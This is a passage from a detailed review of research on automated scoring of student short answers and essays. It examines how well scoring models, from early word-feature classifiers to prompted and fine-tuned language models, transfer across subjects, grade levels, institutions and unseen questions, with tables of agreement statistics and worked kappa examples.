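Subject mattered almost as much as the algorithm and far more than school level. The shares attributed to these factors add up to 1.68, which is more than 1, so they must overlap. For example, if researchers in one subject tended to use a better algorithm or easier questions, part of the apparent effect of subject would come from those choices.

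The meta-analysis compares models that researchers trained separately in each subject. Suppose biology models average a kappa of 0.75 and physics models 0.60. Physics answers may be harder to score, or physics researchers may have had less training data. Neither figure measures how well a biology model would score physics answers. It could do nearly as well as the physics models or fail completely. The results also predate scoring with prompted large language models, so the algorithm, an important factor, has changed a great deal since.

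### One grading procedure for mathematics, science and English

Two papers from 2026 each tested one scoring method in several subjects. In both, the developers supplied new materials for each subject, so neither paper tested whether a model trained on scored answers from one subject could score answers from another. Good results therefore show that a school could reuse the method if it provided the same kind of materials, but not that scored physics answers could replace scored history answers.

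Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, used 822 student responses to 166 items from Massachusetts state tests. There were 332 responses in mathematics, 262 in science and 228 in English. Students were in grades 3 to 10 for mathematics and English, and in grade 5, grade 8 or high school for science. For each item, a language model received the question, the official rubric, example answers at different score levels and general grading instructions. The researchers compared four commercial models released in 2025, and obtained these QWK values:

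| Model | Mathematics | Science | English: reading and analysis | English: writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.951 | 0.831 | 0.785 | 0.495 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.874 | not calculated | 0.564 | 0.393 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.808 | 0.818 | 0.890 | 0.755 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.841 | 0.778 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that the models do best where answers can be checked against definite criteria, as in mathematics and science. The results for the two OpenAI models support this, but both Claude models agreed best with human scorers on reading and analysis. All four models agreed least with human scorers on writing, where GPT-5's agreement fell far more than Claude Haiku 4.5's. The effect of subject therefore varied greatly between models, and a school that picked GPT-5 for its mathematics results would have made a poor choice for English.

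The science QWK values, which were above 0.8, probably overstate agreement. The models gave exactly the human score on only 54 to 58 percent of science answers. The items had different score ranges, and pooling them can raise QWK. If one item has a maximum of 1 and another a maximum of 4, human and model scores will tend to rise together because both stay within those limits. There were also only about five responses per item, too few to show which items the models scored badly.

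Missing results make the comparison even less certain. GPT-5 returned usable scores for 158 of the 262 science responses, while Claude Haiku 4.5 returned 255. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that failures may be more common on long or complex answers, which would make the remaining results look too good. They also found that the models tended not to give scores of zero, even with instructions meant to prevent leniency. They don't state whether the example answers in the prompts were kept separate from the test responses.

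### Adapting to a subject with 20 scored answers

In *TeachGrade*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a language model each subject's grading conventions without retraining it. They used SAS-Bench, a collection of exam answers in nine subjects, divided into 12 groups by subject and question format, such as physics short answers or English fill-in-the-blank questions. They set aside 20 teacher-scored answers from each group, most of them scored step by step, and tested the system on 3,829 others.

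A language model first reads the 20 answers and writes rules about how the teachers gave credit. One rule for politics was to give about half the credit when a student states a correct principle but doesn't apply it sufficiently to the source material. The system also stores the scored steps as examples. When it grades a new answer, it first estimates how complete each step is and retrieves up to six teacher-scored steps with similar content and completeness. It then grades the whole answer without seeing its preliminary scores.

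With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average QWK across the 12 groups was 0.847, compared with a baseline of 0.752 when the model graded from the question, reference information and rubric alone. But two of the groups account for about two-thirds of that gain. Mathematics fill-in-the-blank questions rose from 0.371 to 0.891, and English ones from 0.477 to 0.725. With Qwen3.8-27B, the average gain was only 0.04. Its baseline on the mathematics questions was already 0.880, so DeepSeek's very low baseline there is due more to the model than to the subject.

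The design mixes familiar and new questions. Yan and colleagues kept the teachers' 20 answers out of the test, but other students' answers to the same questions could be in it. The test answers cover 1,019 questions, and the 240 teacher-scored answers can cover at most 240 of them, so at least three-quarters of the questions had no scored example. This is encouraging for new questions within a subject, but the paper doesn't report those questions separately, so how much performance drops on them is unknown. The method did much worse on the English-language ASAP answers, where it raised QWK from about 0.53 to 0.55 on one set of human scores, well below the usual threshold of 0.70.

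The most direct evidence about changing subjects comes from an earlier version of TeachGrade, which the researchers had designed for mathematical short answers. They applied it to all 12 groups before adding the step that adapts the rules to each subject. These are the QWK values for the six short-answer groups:

| Short answers in | Direct prompting | Version designed for mathematics | Version adapted to each subject |
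|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.812 | 0.866 | 0.861 |
| Physics | 0.630 | 0.587 | 0.698 |
| History | 0.893 | 0.878 | 0.901 |
| Geography | 0.626 | 0.611 | 0.649 |
| Politics | 0.918 | 0.814 | 0.922 |
| Chinese | 0.800 | 0.640 | 0.787 |

The mathematical version did worse than direct prompting in every subject except mathematics. In one politics answer, a student made three valid points in unexpected wording. The teacher and the adapted version both gave these points 6, 6 and 3 marks, but the mathematical version gave them 4, 4 and 2.

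However, the mathematical version beat direct prompting on all six groups of fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions. It raised QWK for Chinese fill-in-the-blank questions from 0.909 to 0.982, although it had lowered QWK for Chinese short answers by 0.16. Conventions designed for mathematics worked in other subjects when the answers were tightly constrained, but failed when students had to explain something in their own words.

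## Transfer across grade levels, schools and years

A scoring model may agree less with human scorers when it is used on a new group of students, even if the question and rubric stay the same, because different students write different answers. In tests with university students, models transferred fairly well between groups, except on ideas that students rarely mention or phrase in many ways. There is much less evidence about transfer from one school grade to another.

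### What changes when the writers change

Suppose a fifth-grade class and a ninth-grade class both explain where a growing tree gets its material. Many fifth graders write one short sentence, with a misspelling or two, saying that the tree eats soil. The ninth graders write more and use terms such as "carbon dioxide", and some make a more advanced mistake, such as claiming that sunlight turns into wood. If only one teacher has covered photosynthesis, full marks could be common in one class and rare in the other.

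Most of these differences are covariate shift (different answers) or prior probability shift (a different share of answers at each score). Concept shift can also occur if human scorers are more lenient with younger children, for example by accepting "air" where they would expect "carbon dioxide" from a ninth grader.

*Operational Automatic Scoring of Text Responses ePIRLS* (2024) tested models on short answers from an international test of online reading. Kappa averaged 0.755 across languages and countries, but agreement tended to be lower where students' wording varied more. The amount of variation depended partly on who the students were.

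Developers can compare the wording of two groups' answers before anyone scores the new ones. In *Ecological diversity methods improve quantitative examination*, Shiroda, Fleming and Haudek compared short answers from different types of college with measures that ecologists use to compare habitats. Such a comparison can show that the new answers are worded differently, but not whether the model will misscore them.

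### When a rare score lowers kappa

Suppose a model accurately scores 90 percent of correct answers and 90 percent of incorrect answers in both an older and a younger grade. Half of the older students' answers are correct, but only a tenth of the younger students' are.

| Out of 1,000 answers | Older grade | Younger grade |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 500 | 100 |
| Correct answers that the model credits | 450 | 90 |
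| Incorrect answers that the model credits | 50 | 90 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.756 |
| **Kappa** | **0.80** | **0.59** |

Kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.59 although the model's error rates are the same, because two scorers who both give mostly zeros will often agree by chance.

The lower figure still matters to a teacher, because half of the answers that the model credits in the younger grade are wrong (90 of 180), compared with a tenth in the older grade (50 of 500). This difference does not show that the model has trouble with younger students' writing.

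To find out whether it does, researchers can compare the error rates at each human score level. They can also calculate the kappa that the old error rates would produce in the new group. Let π be the share of new answers that are correct, a the model's accuracy on correct answers, b its accuracy on incorrect ones, and m the share of answers that it credits. Then

m = πa + (1 − π)(1 − b)

pₒ = πa + (1 − π)b

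pₑ = πm + (1 − π)(1 − m)

and kappa follows from pₒ and pₑ as usual. If the younger grade's actual kappa were 0.45, the total drop would be 0.35. Rarity would account for 0.21 of it, and additional errors for the other 0.14.

If a model performs worse on younger students' answers only because the score frequencies have changed, developers can make it more cautious about giving credit. If its error rates have risen, they probably need scored answers from the younger students. To tell which has happened, developers need enough answers at the rare score, because with only ten correct answers, a single error changes the model's accuracy on them by ten percentage points.

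### Biology students at two universities

The 2011 evolution study, *Applying Computerized-Scoring Models of Written Biological Explanations across Courses and Colleges*, used the same four questions with three groups of students: non-majors at Ohio State University, non-majors at Michigan State University, and biology majors at Michigan State. Two experts scored 2,556 explanations for five ideas, agreeing with a kappa of at least 0.988. The researchers then trained the SIDE program on 500 explanations from one group and tested it on 500 from another, for all six combinations of training and test group.

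| Idea | Kappa with a new group | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Heredity | Above 0.80 | Students used consistent wording |
| Limited resources | Above 0.80, with minor exceptions | Students used consistent wording |
| Variation | Above 0.80 | Most students wrote "mutation", though some used rarer phrases |
| Competition | Usually below 0.80 | Only 1 to 2 percent of answers mentioned it |
| Differential survival | Usually below 0.80 | Many students mentioned it, in many different ways |

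Raw agreement can hide a model's failure to detect a rare idea such as competition, which about 10 in 500 answers mentioned. A model that missed five of those ten and made no other mistakes would agree with the human scorers on 99 percent of answers, yet its kappa would be 0.66. The low kappa correctly indicates a problem, because the model would have missed half of the answers it was supposed to find.

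Differences in vocabulary caused the problem with differential survival. The word "differential" appeared 12 times in the 500 answers from Michigan State's non-majors, three times in those from Ohio State's non-majors, and once in those from Michigan State's majors. SIDE therefore used the word as a sign of the idea only when it was trained on answers from Michigan State's non-majors. The researchers suggest that students may have been repeating their instructors' phrases.

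Differences between institutions did not reliably predict how well a model would transfer. The researchers also correlated the number of ideas that SIDE found in each answer with the number that the experts found. Transferring models between the two groups at Michigan State gave a correlation of 0.82 in both directions. Between the non-majors at the two universities, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.80. They were highest, at 0.85 and 0.87, between Ohio State's non-majors and Michigan State's majors, who differed in both university and course.

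Increasing the training set from 500 to 1,056 answers raised kappa in nine of ten tests, but usually not by much. Only one more result passed 0.80, for the idea of competition in answers from Michigan State's non-majors. The larger set expanded SIDE's word list from 268 to 386 words, which helped with ideas that students express in many ways. But kappa rose by only 0.04 to 0.05 for heredity, and could still be as low as 0.69 for differential survival.

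The number of examples of each idea matters more than the total number of answers. *Using machine learning to interpret NGSS tasks at scale*, from the Carbon TIME project, similarly found that 75 examples of each type of answer in the project's rubrics were usually enough, and that more than 125 added little. If 2 percent of students mention competition, collecting 75 examples would take about 3,750 answers.

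When the 2011 team examined SIDE's errors, they found several causes:

- **Misspellings:** SIDE missed ideas in answers with words such as "preditor" and "servive", which the human scorers understood easily.
- **Scattered words:** One student used "survive" and "longer" in separate sentences, and SIDE credited the idea of surviving longer.
- **Rare expressions:** "Mutant gene" clearly refers to a cause of variation, but too few students wrote it for SIDE to learn it.
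- **Missing links:** Some answers contained many key terms but left out an important part of the idea.

The team recommended running a spell-checker while students write, collecting more examples of rare ideas, and letting people adjust the models by hand.

The study doesn't show how much agreement SIDE lost when scoring new students, because the only results for a model's own group came from the answers used to train it, which inflates them. The students were also mostly white undergraduates at large Midwestern universities, and the researchers declined to claim that the models would work for all introductory biology students.

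*AI in biology education assessment* (2024), Nehm's review of a decade of research on EvoGrader, also lists how instructors talk among the influences on scoring performance, along with the language of the discipline, writing fatigue, test conditions and characteristics of English learners. Some of these can vary even when the students stay the same. For example, a tired student may write a vaguer answer to the fourth question than to the first, so the order of the questions could affect agreement.

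### Essays from another college in later years

*Utility-Value Score* (Beigman Klebanov, Priniski and colleagues, 2018) tested a model on essays several years newer than its training data. First-year students chose a topic from their science course and explained how it was relevant to their own lives. Human scorers rated the explanation from 0 to 4. A statement of how muscles work would earn 0, while an explanation of how knowing about muscle growth improves one's football training would earn 4. The model used 20 measures, including counts of pronouns, common words, and words about health and diet. It was trained on 2,766 biology essays from one institution.

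| Test essays | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Biology, same institution | 0.78 |
| Biology, second institution | 0.70 |
| Psychology, second institution | 0.57 |

The training essays date from 2012 to 2014, and the essays from the second institution date from 2015 to 2016. The loss of 0.08 in biology therefore combines the effects of new students, a new institution and later years.

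Psychology lost a further 0.13, but much of that may be due to the distribution of scores. In psychology, 66 percent of essays received a 3 and another 25 percent a 4. Those frequencies imply a standard deviation of about 0.82, compared with 1.13 for biology at the same institution. Like QWK, a correlation tends to fall when scores are bunched together. A standard correction, with u for the ratio of the two standard deviations (1.38), is

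r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r at 0.57, the corrected correlation is 0.69, almost the same as in biology. The correction is rough because it assumes a straight-line relation between human and model scores and equal errors at every level. The subject probably had some effect of its own, since removing the word lists on topics such as health raised the correlation to 0.60, and also removing the measures of general vocabulary raised it to 0.62.

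A scoring model's weakness can matter more when the mix of scores changes. At a third institution, students wrote about helping their community, and about 85 percent of their essays received a 0 or 1. At the first institution, 72 percent had received a 3 or 4. Beigman Klebanov and colleagues considered the distributions too different to try the original model. In an earlier test, that model had correctly identified only 6 of 31 essays that deserved a 0. This hardly mattered at the first institution, where 4 percent of essays scored 0, but it would matter more at the third, where about 40 percent did.

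Retraining on essays from the third institution, using the same measures, didn't help much. The new models were 62 to 70 percent accurate at separating essays scoring 0 from the rest, while always guessing the more common category would have been 58 to 63 percent accurate. Both the task and the students had changed, so these results don't isolate the effect of the institution.

### Tests between school grades

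Researchers have rarely trained a science-scoring model on one school grade and tested it on another. Bradford and colleagues moved models between seventh and ninth grade, but the topic changed too. Tian and colleagues pooled three school levels in their overall science figures. Zhai, Shi and Nehm found a weak effect of school level in their meta-analysis, but each of the models behind that finding had trained on the level it scored.

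*Assessing Students' Use of Evidence and Organization in Response-to-Text Writing* (Rahimi, Litman and colleagues, 2017) reports a more direct test, in essay scoring. Students read a text about fighting poverty and had to support an opinion with evidence from it. The researchers trained models on essays from grades 5 and 6 and tested them on essays from grades 6 to 8, then did the reverse. One model used the 500 most informative words. Another used measures based on the rubric, such as how many pieces of evidence an essay contained and how specific they were.

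The rubric-based model scored the use of evidence significantly better than the word-based model, whether the two trained on the younger or the older students' essays. The word-based model did worse when it trained on the older students' essays, which were fewer, while the rubric-based model did about equally well either way. This is encouraging for science models that compare answers with a rubric, but the test was fairly easy because both sets included sixth graders, which made the age difference small. The sets also differed in size, which makes it hard to separate the effect of age from that of having less training data.

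*Promoting Agency Among Upper Elementary School Teachers and Students* (2025) pooled science answers from grades 3 to 5. Researchers at the University of Oregon trained a word-feature model on 300 answers and tested it on 141 others. Its QWK was 0.72, while human scorers typically reached 0.60 to 0.75 with one another. A simple model can therefore agree with human scorers about as well as they agree with each other, even on answers from children who are still learning to write. Because the test set was small, the true QWK could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.64 to 0.80.

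The study can't show whether a model trained on fifth graders would work for third graders, because the researchers neither held out a grade nor reported results by grade. They also describe a follow-up on 441 answers in which QWK stayed above 0.70. Since 441 is exactly the sum of the 300 training answers and the 141 test answers, the follow-up probably included answers the model was trained on.

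Researchers could test transfer between grade levels directly by giving the same science questions to students in two grades, training one model on each grade with equal numbers of answers, and testing both models on new answers from both grades.

### Spelling mistakes

Spelling, one of the most obvious differences between younger and older writers, may cause less trouble than the errors in the 2011 study suggest. *The Influence of Spelling Errors on Content Scoring Performance* (Horbach, Ding and Zesch, 2017) studied spelling mistakes in the ASAP answers and found that models using both whole words and short letter sequences were robust to mistakes up to the rate found in those answers. Letter sequences help because a misspelled word usually keeps some of them. A model that counts only whole words treats "preditor" and "predator" as different words, but the two share three of their six three-letter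 sequences ("pre", "red" and "tor").

This finding doesn't settle the question for younger children, who may make mistakes more often than the ASAP students did. The Carbon TIME team cites older research in which human scorers marked down answers with spelling errors even when spelling was irrelevant. A model trained on such scores could learn the same bias, which would affect more answers in a grade with weaker spelling.

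Kim, Passonneau and colleagues (2025), in *NLP-Enabled Automated Assessment of Scientific Explanations*, tested whether PyrEval, an automated scoring tool, penalises essays that depart from standard written English. They compared its scores with manual scores on essays in which 307 eighth graders explained their roller-coaster designs, and found no such penalty. This is good evidence for this tool and age group, but spelling may matter more in a one-sentence answer, where a misspelled word can be the only sign of an idea.

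In 2026, *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* proposed a shared set of test essays from schools and universities, some with typical spelling and grammar mistakes. A similar set of science answers would let developers test a model across several age groups before using it.

### English learners

English learners may understand the science but express it in wording that is rare in a model's training data. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, tested this with 21 questions from California's grade 8 science test, each scored from 0 to 2. About 15 percent of the students were English learners. For each question, the researchers fine-tuned four BERT models on the same number of answers. One model was trained only on answers from English learners, one only on answers from other students,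 one on the natural mix of the two groups, and one on an equal mix.

They then compared the average scores of English learners and other students. The table shows the median gap between the two groups, by how many learner answers were available per question:

| Source of the scores | About 30,000 (6 questions) | About 1,000 (5 questions) | About 200 (10 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human scorers | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
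| Model trained on other students only | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Model trained on the natural mix | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Model trained on an equal mix | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Model trained on English learners only | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The test of transfer is the model trained only on answers from students who weren't English learners. With enough training data, its score gap between the two groups was within about 0.01 of the gap in human scores, so it didn't systematically mark English learners down compared with the human scorers.

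With about 200 training answers, the model trained only on English learners had a median accuracy of 54 percent, compared with 74 to 76 percent for the other three. English learners had lower average scores, so its training set included fewer high-scoring answers, and the model probably gave low scores to nearly everyone. The small gap of 0.14 is therefore not evidence of fairness.

Guo and colleagues conclude that bias is a concern only when training data are scarce. The gaps in the table support this, but the accuracy results are weaker evidence because the researchers tested every model on the natural mix of students. If a model were 10 percentage points less accurate for English learners, its overall accuracy would fall by only about 1.5 points.

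The researchers found no significant difference between the human and model gaps for the five questions with about 1,000 learner answers, but this result adds little. With five questions, the test they used can't produce a p-value below 0.0625, so no difference, however large, could have been significant at the usual 0.05 level.

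## Models trained on many tasks that read the rubric

Developers can prepare a scoring model for new questions by training it on many tasks and giving it the rubric with every answer. A model that learns to compare answers with rubrics can score a new task as soon as someone has written its rubric.

Heilman and Madnani of ETS built an early system of this kind for the 2013 SemEval competition. It combined word patterns specific to each question with general measures of how closely an answer resembled the reference answer. Only the general measures could carry over to new questions.

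Sharing one model between tasks is not enough to let it score new ones. *Efficient Multi-Task Inferencing with a Shared Backbone and Lightweight Task-Specific Adapters* (Latif, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used one language model for 27 tasks and added a small set of extra parameters for each. The average QWK was 0.848, compared with 0.888 for full fine-tuning. Running many scoring models this way takes less computing, but each new task still needs scored answers to train its own parameters.

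### Rubric retrieval

The main method in *ALICE* is rubric retrieval, which treats scoring as a search for the level description that best fits the answer. The program pairs the answer with each level of the task's rubric. A language model processes one pair at a time, with or without the question and sample solution, and outputs an alignment score z for each. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

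P(level j) = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The sum runs over the levels of that task only, and the program chooses the level with the highest probability. Take the student who wrote, about the solar cell, that the more the angle differs, the more the readings differ. With invented alignment scores, the calculation is:

| Level | Alignment score z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (incorrect) | 0.4 | 1.49 | 0.115 |
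| 1 (partly correct) | 2.1 | 8.17 | 0.629 |
| 2 (correct) | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.256 |

The program gives the answer a 1, as the human annotators did. In training, the penalty is −ln P for the level the annotators chose, which is 0.46 here. If they had chosen level 2, the penalty would have been 1.36, and training would have raised the alignment score for level 2 and lowered the others.

An ordinary classifier has a fixed set of outputs, so one built for three score levels can't score a task with four. Rubric retrieval can handle a fourth level by adding one more pair, made up of the student's response and the rubric's description of that level.

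The model has to weigh the levels against each other because their descriptions overlap. An answer with two correct statements about the solar cell also contains one correct statement, so it fits level 2 and partly fits level 1. A model that judged each level separately could accept both. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to compare neighbouring levels throughout ALICE, and found that these levels often overlapped and usually didn't contradict each other.

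### How much the ALICE models lost on new questions

Sun and colleagues drew 22 of ALICE's 112 tasks at random and kept all 3,096 answers to them out of training. They trained on 10,781 answers to the other 90 tasks and tested on the remaining 2,695 answers to those 90 tasks as unseen answers.

The models scored overall correctness, knowledge elements and skills. Knowledge elements are the scientific concepts that a question targets, such as energy conversion in the solar-cell task. A student reaches the top level for energy conversion by indicating that radiation becomes electrical energy, and a lower level by using the idea of conversion to explain something else. Skills are practices such as reasoning from evidence, and annotators usually marked them as present or absent.

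The best model for overall correctness was a three-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. It received the question and sample solution as well as the answer and rubric. Its results are below. Macro-F1 again counts every score level equally.

| | Macro-F1, unseen answers | Macro-F1, unseen questions | QWK, unseen answers | QWK, unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall correctness | 0.767 | 0.695 | 0.777 | 0.696 |
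| Knowledge elements | 0.710 | 0.578 | 0.833 | 0.646 |
| Skills | 0.718 | 0.650 | 0.691 | 0.560 |

Performance on knowledge elements fell the most on both measures, by 0.13 in macro-F1 and 0.19 in QWK. One likely reason is that a concept can be the target of one question and irrelevant to another. For skills, macro-F1 fell slightly less than it did for overall correctness (0.068 against 0.072), but QWK fell more (0.13 against 0.08).

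Human annotators agreed with each other on knowledge elements with a QWK of 0.72 to 0.86, depending on the subject. The model's QWK was within that range on familiar questions and below it on new ones. The same was true of skills, where the annotators' QWK was 0.65 to 0.78.

Some of these losses may have occurred because the 22 held-out tasks were harder to score. Sun and colleagues didn't train a model on those tasks for comparison. Twelve of the 22 are in chemistry and only two are in physics, which is too few to compare subjects. The split also ignored who wrote each answer. If the same students appear in both the training and test data, the results on new questions could be too high.

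A single model trained on many tasks can match the agreement of separate models on familiar tasks. Sun and colleagues also trained one rubric-retrieval model on all ten ASAP questions. Its average QWK was 0.791, equal to that of the best earlier system in their comparison, which used a separate model for each question.

### What rubric text adds to an ordinary classifier

Sun and colleagues compared rubric retrieval with classifiers that received the answer and sample solution and chose among fixed levels. In another version, the classifiers also received the question and the full rubric. Averaging the macro-F1 of the six language models they fine-tuned gives these results on unseen questions:

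| Method and input | Overall correctness | Knowledge elements | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: answer and sample solution | 0.629 | 0.432 | 0.495 |
| Classifier: question and rubric added | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.554 |
| Rubric retrieval: answer and rubric | 0.637 | 0.541 | 0.572 |
| Rubric retrieval: question and sample solution added | 0.639 | 0.534 | 0.586 |

Adding the question and rubric made almost no difference to how well the classifiers scored overall correctness, probably because the sample solution already shows what a correct answer looks like. The sample solution does not show what counts as a targeted use of a concept or as adequate reasoning, and the classifiers improved by 0.06 to 0.07 on those two scores. Sun and colleagues conclude that rubric information is the key to generalising across questions, but their comparison can't fully establish this because they added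 the question and the rubric together.

The results on familiar questions also complicate that conclusion. For skills, the extra text raised the classifiers' average macro-F1 by only 0.01 on familiar questions and by 0.06 on new ones, so it mainly helped with transfer. For knowledge elements, it raised macro-F1 by 0.10 on familiar questions and 0.07 on new ones. Without the text, four of the six classifiers had scored only about 0.55 on familiar questions. Much of the improvement on knowledge elements therefore came from giving the classifiers information they needed for familiar questions too.

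More text can also make a model worse. The score of XLM-RoBERTa, an older type of language model, fell from 0.509 to 0.383 on knowledge elements in new questions when rubric retrieval included the question and sample solution. The same addition raised the best Llama model's macro-F1 for overall correctness from 0.626 to 0.695.

Some design choices hardly matter until the questions are new. Sun and colleagues trained the best Llama model in two other ways, one in which it judged each answer–level pair separately and one in which it processed the answer and the level descriptions apart from each other. These are its macro-F1 values for overall correctness:

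| Design | Unseen answers | Unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric retrieval with competing levels | 0.767 | 0.695 |
| Each pair judged separately | 0.754 | 0.659 |
| Answer and level descriptions processed apart | 0.755 | 0.624 |

The last design lowers performance by only 0.012 on unseen answers but by 0.071 on new questions. A developer who tested only on unseen answers might therefore choose it to save computation and miss the larger drop. However, one of the smaller Llama models did slightly better on new questions with this design.

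### Untrained models on the same questions

Sun and colleagues also prompted five language models to score the new questions without any training on ALICE. The strongest was GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The table compares its macro-F1 with that of the fine-tuned Llama model:

| Model and input | Overall correctness | Knowledge elements | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, names of the levels only | 0.433 | 0.426 | 0.439 |
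| GPT-5 mini, rubric | 0.640 | 0.598 | 0.576 |
| GPT-5 mini, rubric, question and sample solution | 0.661 | 0.599 | 0.595 |
| Fine-tuned Llama, same full input | 0.695 | 0.578 | 0.650 |

Adding rubric text raised GPT-5 mini's macro-F1 by 0.14 to 0.21. With the full input, it beat the fine-tuned model on knowledge elements, with a larger lead in QWK (0.704 against 0.646) than in macro-F1. On skills, its QWK was far lower than the fine-tuned model's (0.334 against 0.560). Training on other tasks therefore clearly helped with some kinds of score but not others.

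Weaker models did not always benefit from the rubric. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, improved from 0.420 to 0.606 on overall correctness but fell from 0.344 to 0.255 on skills.

### Processing all the levels at once

Rubric retrieval runs the language model once per level, so a task with four levels takes about four times as much computation as a single run. In *Are rubrics all you need?*, Gombert, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried a design that needs less computation, and Sun and colleagues developed it further in *Rubric Spans are Label Representations*. The model receives the question, the answer and all the level descriptions as one text. The program then computes a score for each level from the model's internal state at the end of that level's description.

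In the more efficient design, the internal state for level 2 also depends on the descriptions of levels 0 and 1, because these language models process text from left to right. This can help on familiar tasks, but it hurts when a new dataset's rubrics follow a different pattern. Sun and colleagues therefore blocked the connections between level descriptions, so that each level's score depends only on its own description, the question and the answer.

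They trained this version on English datasets and tested it on other datasets. The blocking, combined with a change in how word positions are numbered, consistently and substantially improved results on a Portuguese dataset, where both the language and the rubric structure were new. On new English data, ordinary rubric retrieval remained competitive.

### The BEA 2026 competition

A competition in 2026 tested many ways of using rubrics on the same German data. Its organisers, who included several of ALICE's creators, used an earlier version of that collection. Gombert, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Report on the BEA 2026 Shared Task on Rubric-based Short Answer Scoring*, describe a design that crossed two kinds of test with two scoring scales:

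| | Three score levels | Two score levels |
|---|---|---|
| **Unseen answers** | Track 1 | Track 3 |
| **Unseen questions** | Track 2 | Track 4 |

The IWM-DKM team won all four tracks. It fine-tuned Qwen models, a family of open language models from China, and combined several of them by voting. Besides the original rubric, the team gave the models background knowledge about the subject and versions of the rubric rewritten as checklists and decision trees. For the solar-cell task, a decision tree could replace the comparison of overlapping descriptions with two simpler questions: whether the answer contains a correct statement about the angle, and whether it contains one about the area. Two yeses would earn a 2, one a 1 and none a 0.

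Netresearch's *When AI Grading Should Hold Back* describes the entry from its own research team, WSE Research, which came second on three tracks and third on the other. It finished only 0.006 to 0.017 points behind the winner, depending on the track. WSE Research also fine-tuned Qwen models, and added similar scored answers to the prompt as examples.

WSE Research's best fine-tuned model reached a QWK of 0.769 on the competition's trial data, according to its abstract in *Proceedings of the 21st Workshop on Innovative Use of NLP* (Kochmar, Alhafni and colleagues, 2026). The best commercial model it prompted, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.748. Fine-tuning helped, but a general model with a good prompt came close. This supports a weaker claim than the one made by Detmar Meurers, who led the winning team. He said in IWM's *AI grades student answers* (2026) that reliable scoring requires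 specific approaches and that "simply using general AI applications" is not enough.

Methods that worked on familiar questions were not always the best on new ones. WSE Research found that combining models helped on familiar questions, but its largest single model did better on new ones. Bexte, Ding and colleagues (*ASLAN at BEA 2026 Shared Task 2*, 2026) got their best results on familiar questions from models that compare answers with one another. For new questions, they relied mainly on a language model prompted with the rubric.

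### A fall from 0.674 to 0.490

*RETUYT-INCO at BEA 2026 Shared Task 2* (Sastre, Remersaro and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with two score levels, QWK was 0.674 on familiar questions and 0.490 on new ones. The team came fourth on both tracks, so the lower figure was not unusually bad for the competition.

The fall of 0.184 overstates the loss from transfer, because the two results came from different methods. On familiar questions, the team used what it calls meta-prompting, in which a language model writes a custom scoring prompt from training examples. Wizwand's *2-Way Classification on BEA Shared Task 2 Track 3 (Unseen Answers)* (2026), a page that collects benchmark results, also lists the team's simpler methods on familiar questions. Its companion page, Wizwand's *2-Way Classification on BEA Shared Task 2 Track 4 (Unseen Questions)* (2026), attributes the 0.490 to a plain prompt.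 Two methods appear on both pages:

| Method | QWK, familiar questions | QWK, new questions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.598 | 0.490 | 0.108 |
| Word-feature classifier | 0.520 | 0.341 | 0.179 |

If the plain prompt contained no scored examples, both sets of questions were equally new to it. Its fall of 0.108 would then mean the held-out questions were harder to score or had a mix of scores that lowers QWK. The remaining 0.076 of the team's total fall is the advantage meta-prompting had given the team on familiar questions. The word-feature classifier fell by 0.071 more than the plain prompt, which is a rough estimate of what it lost through transfer.

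Gombert and colleagues conclude that the most successful systems turned the rubric's meaning into explicit steps and that generalising to unseen questions "remains a central challenge".

### Adding a few scored answers from the new task

A school that introduces a new question can often score a few dozen answers by hand. In *Cross-prompt Pre-finetuning of Language Models for Short Answer Scoring*, Funayama, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2025) studied how to combine a small set of scored answers like this with training on other tasks. They extended the earlier Japanese experiment with BERT to two larger language models, the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, both with extra training in Japanese.

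The method again trains a model on known tasks and then fine-tunes it on a few answers to the new task, but the larger models receive the whole rubric instead of key phrases. Fine-tuning doesn't require the answers used in the initial training, so a testing organisation could share a trained model with schools without giving them other students' work.

The new tasks were the 21 scoring criteria from the BERT experiment. The table shows the QWK on these tasks before any fine-tuning on answers to them. The QWK between two professional scorers was 0.87.

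| Scored examples in the prompt | 8B, no training on scoring | 8B, after phase one | 70B, no training on scoring | 70B, after phase one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.74 |

Training on other tasks raised the QWK by 0.55 for the smaller model and 0.42 for the larger one when the prompt contained no examples. Adding examples after this training slightly improved the larger model's results and slightly worsened the smaller one's. The QWK started very low partly because the models were weak. The researchers consider them comparable to GPT-3.5 at best. GPT-5 mini did far better on ALICE without such training, so a current model would probably gain less from it.

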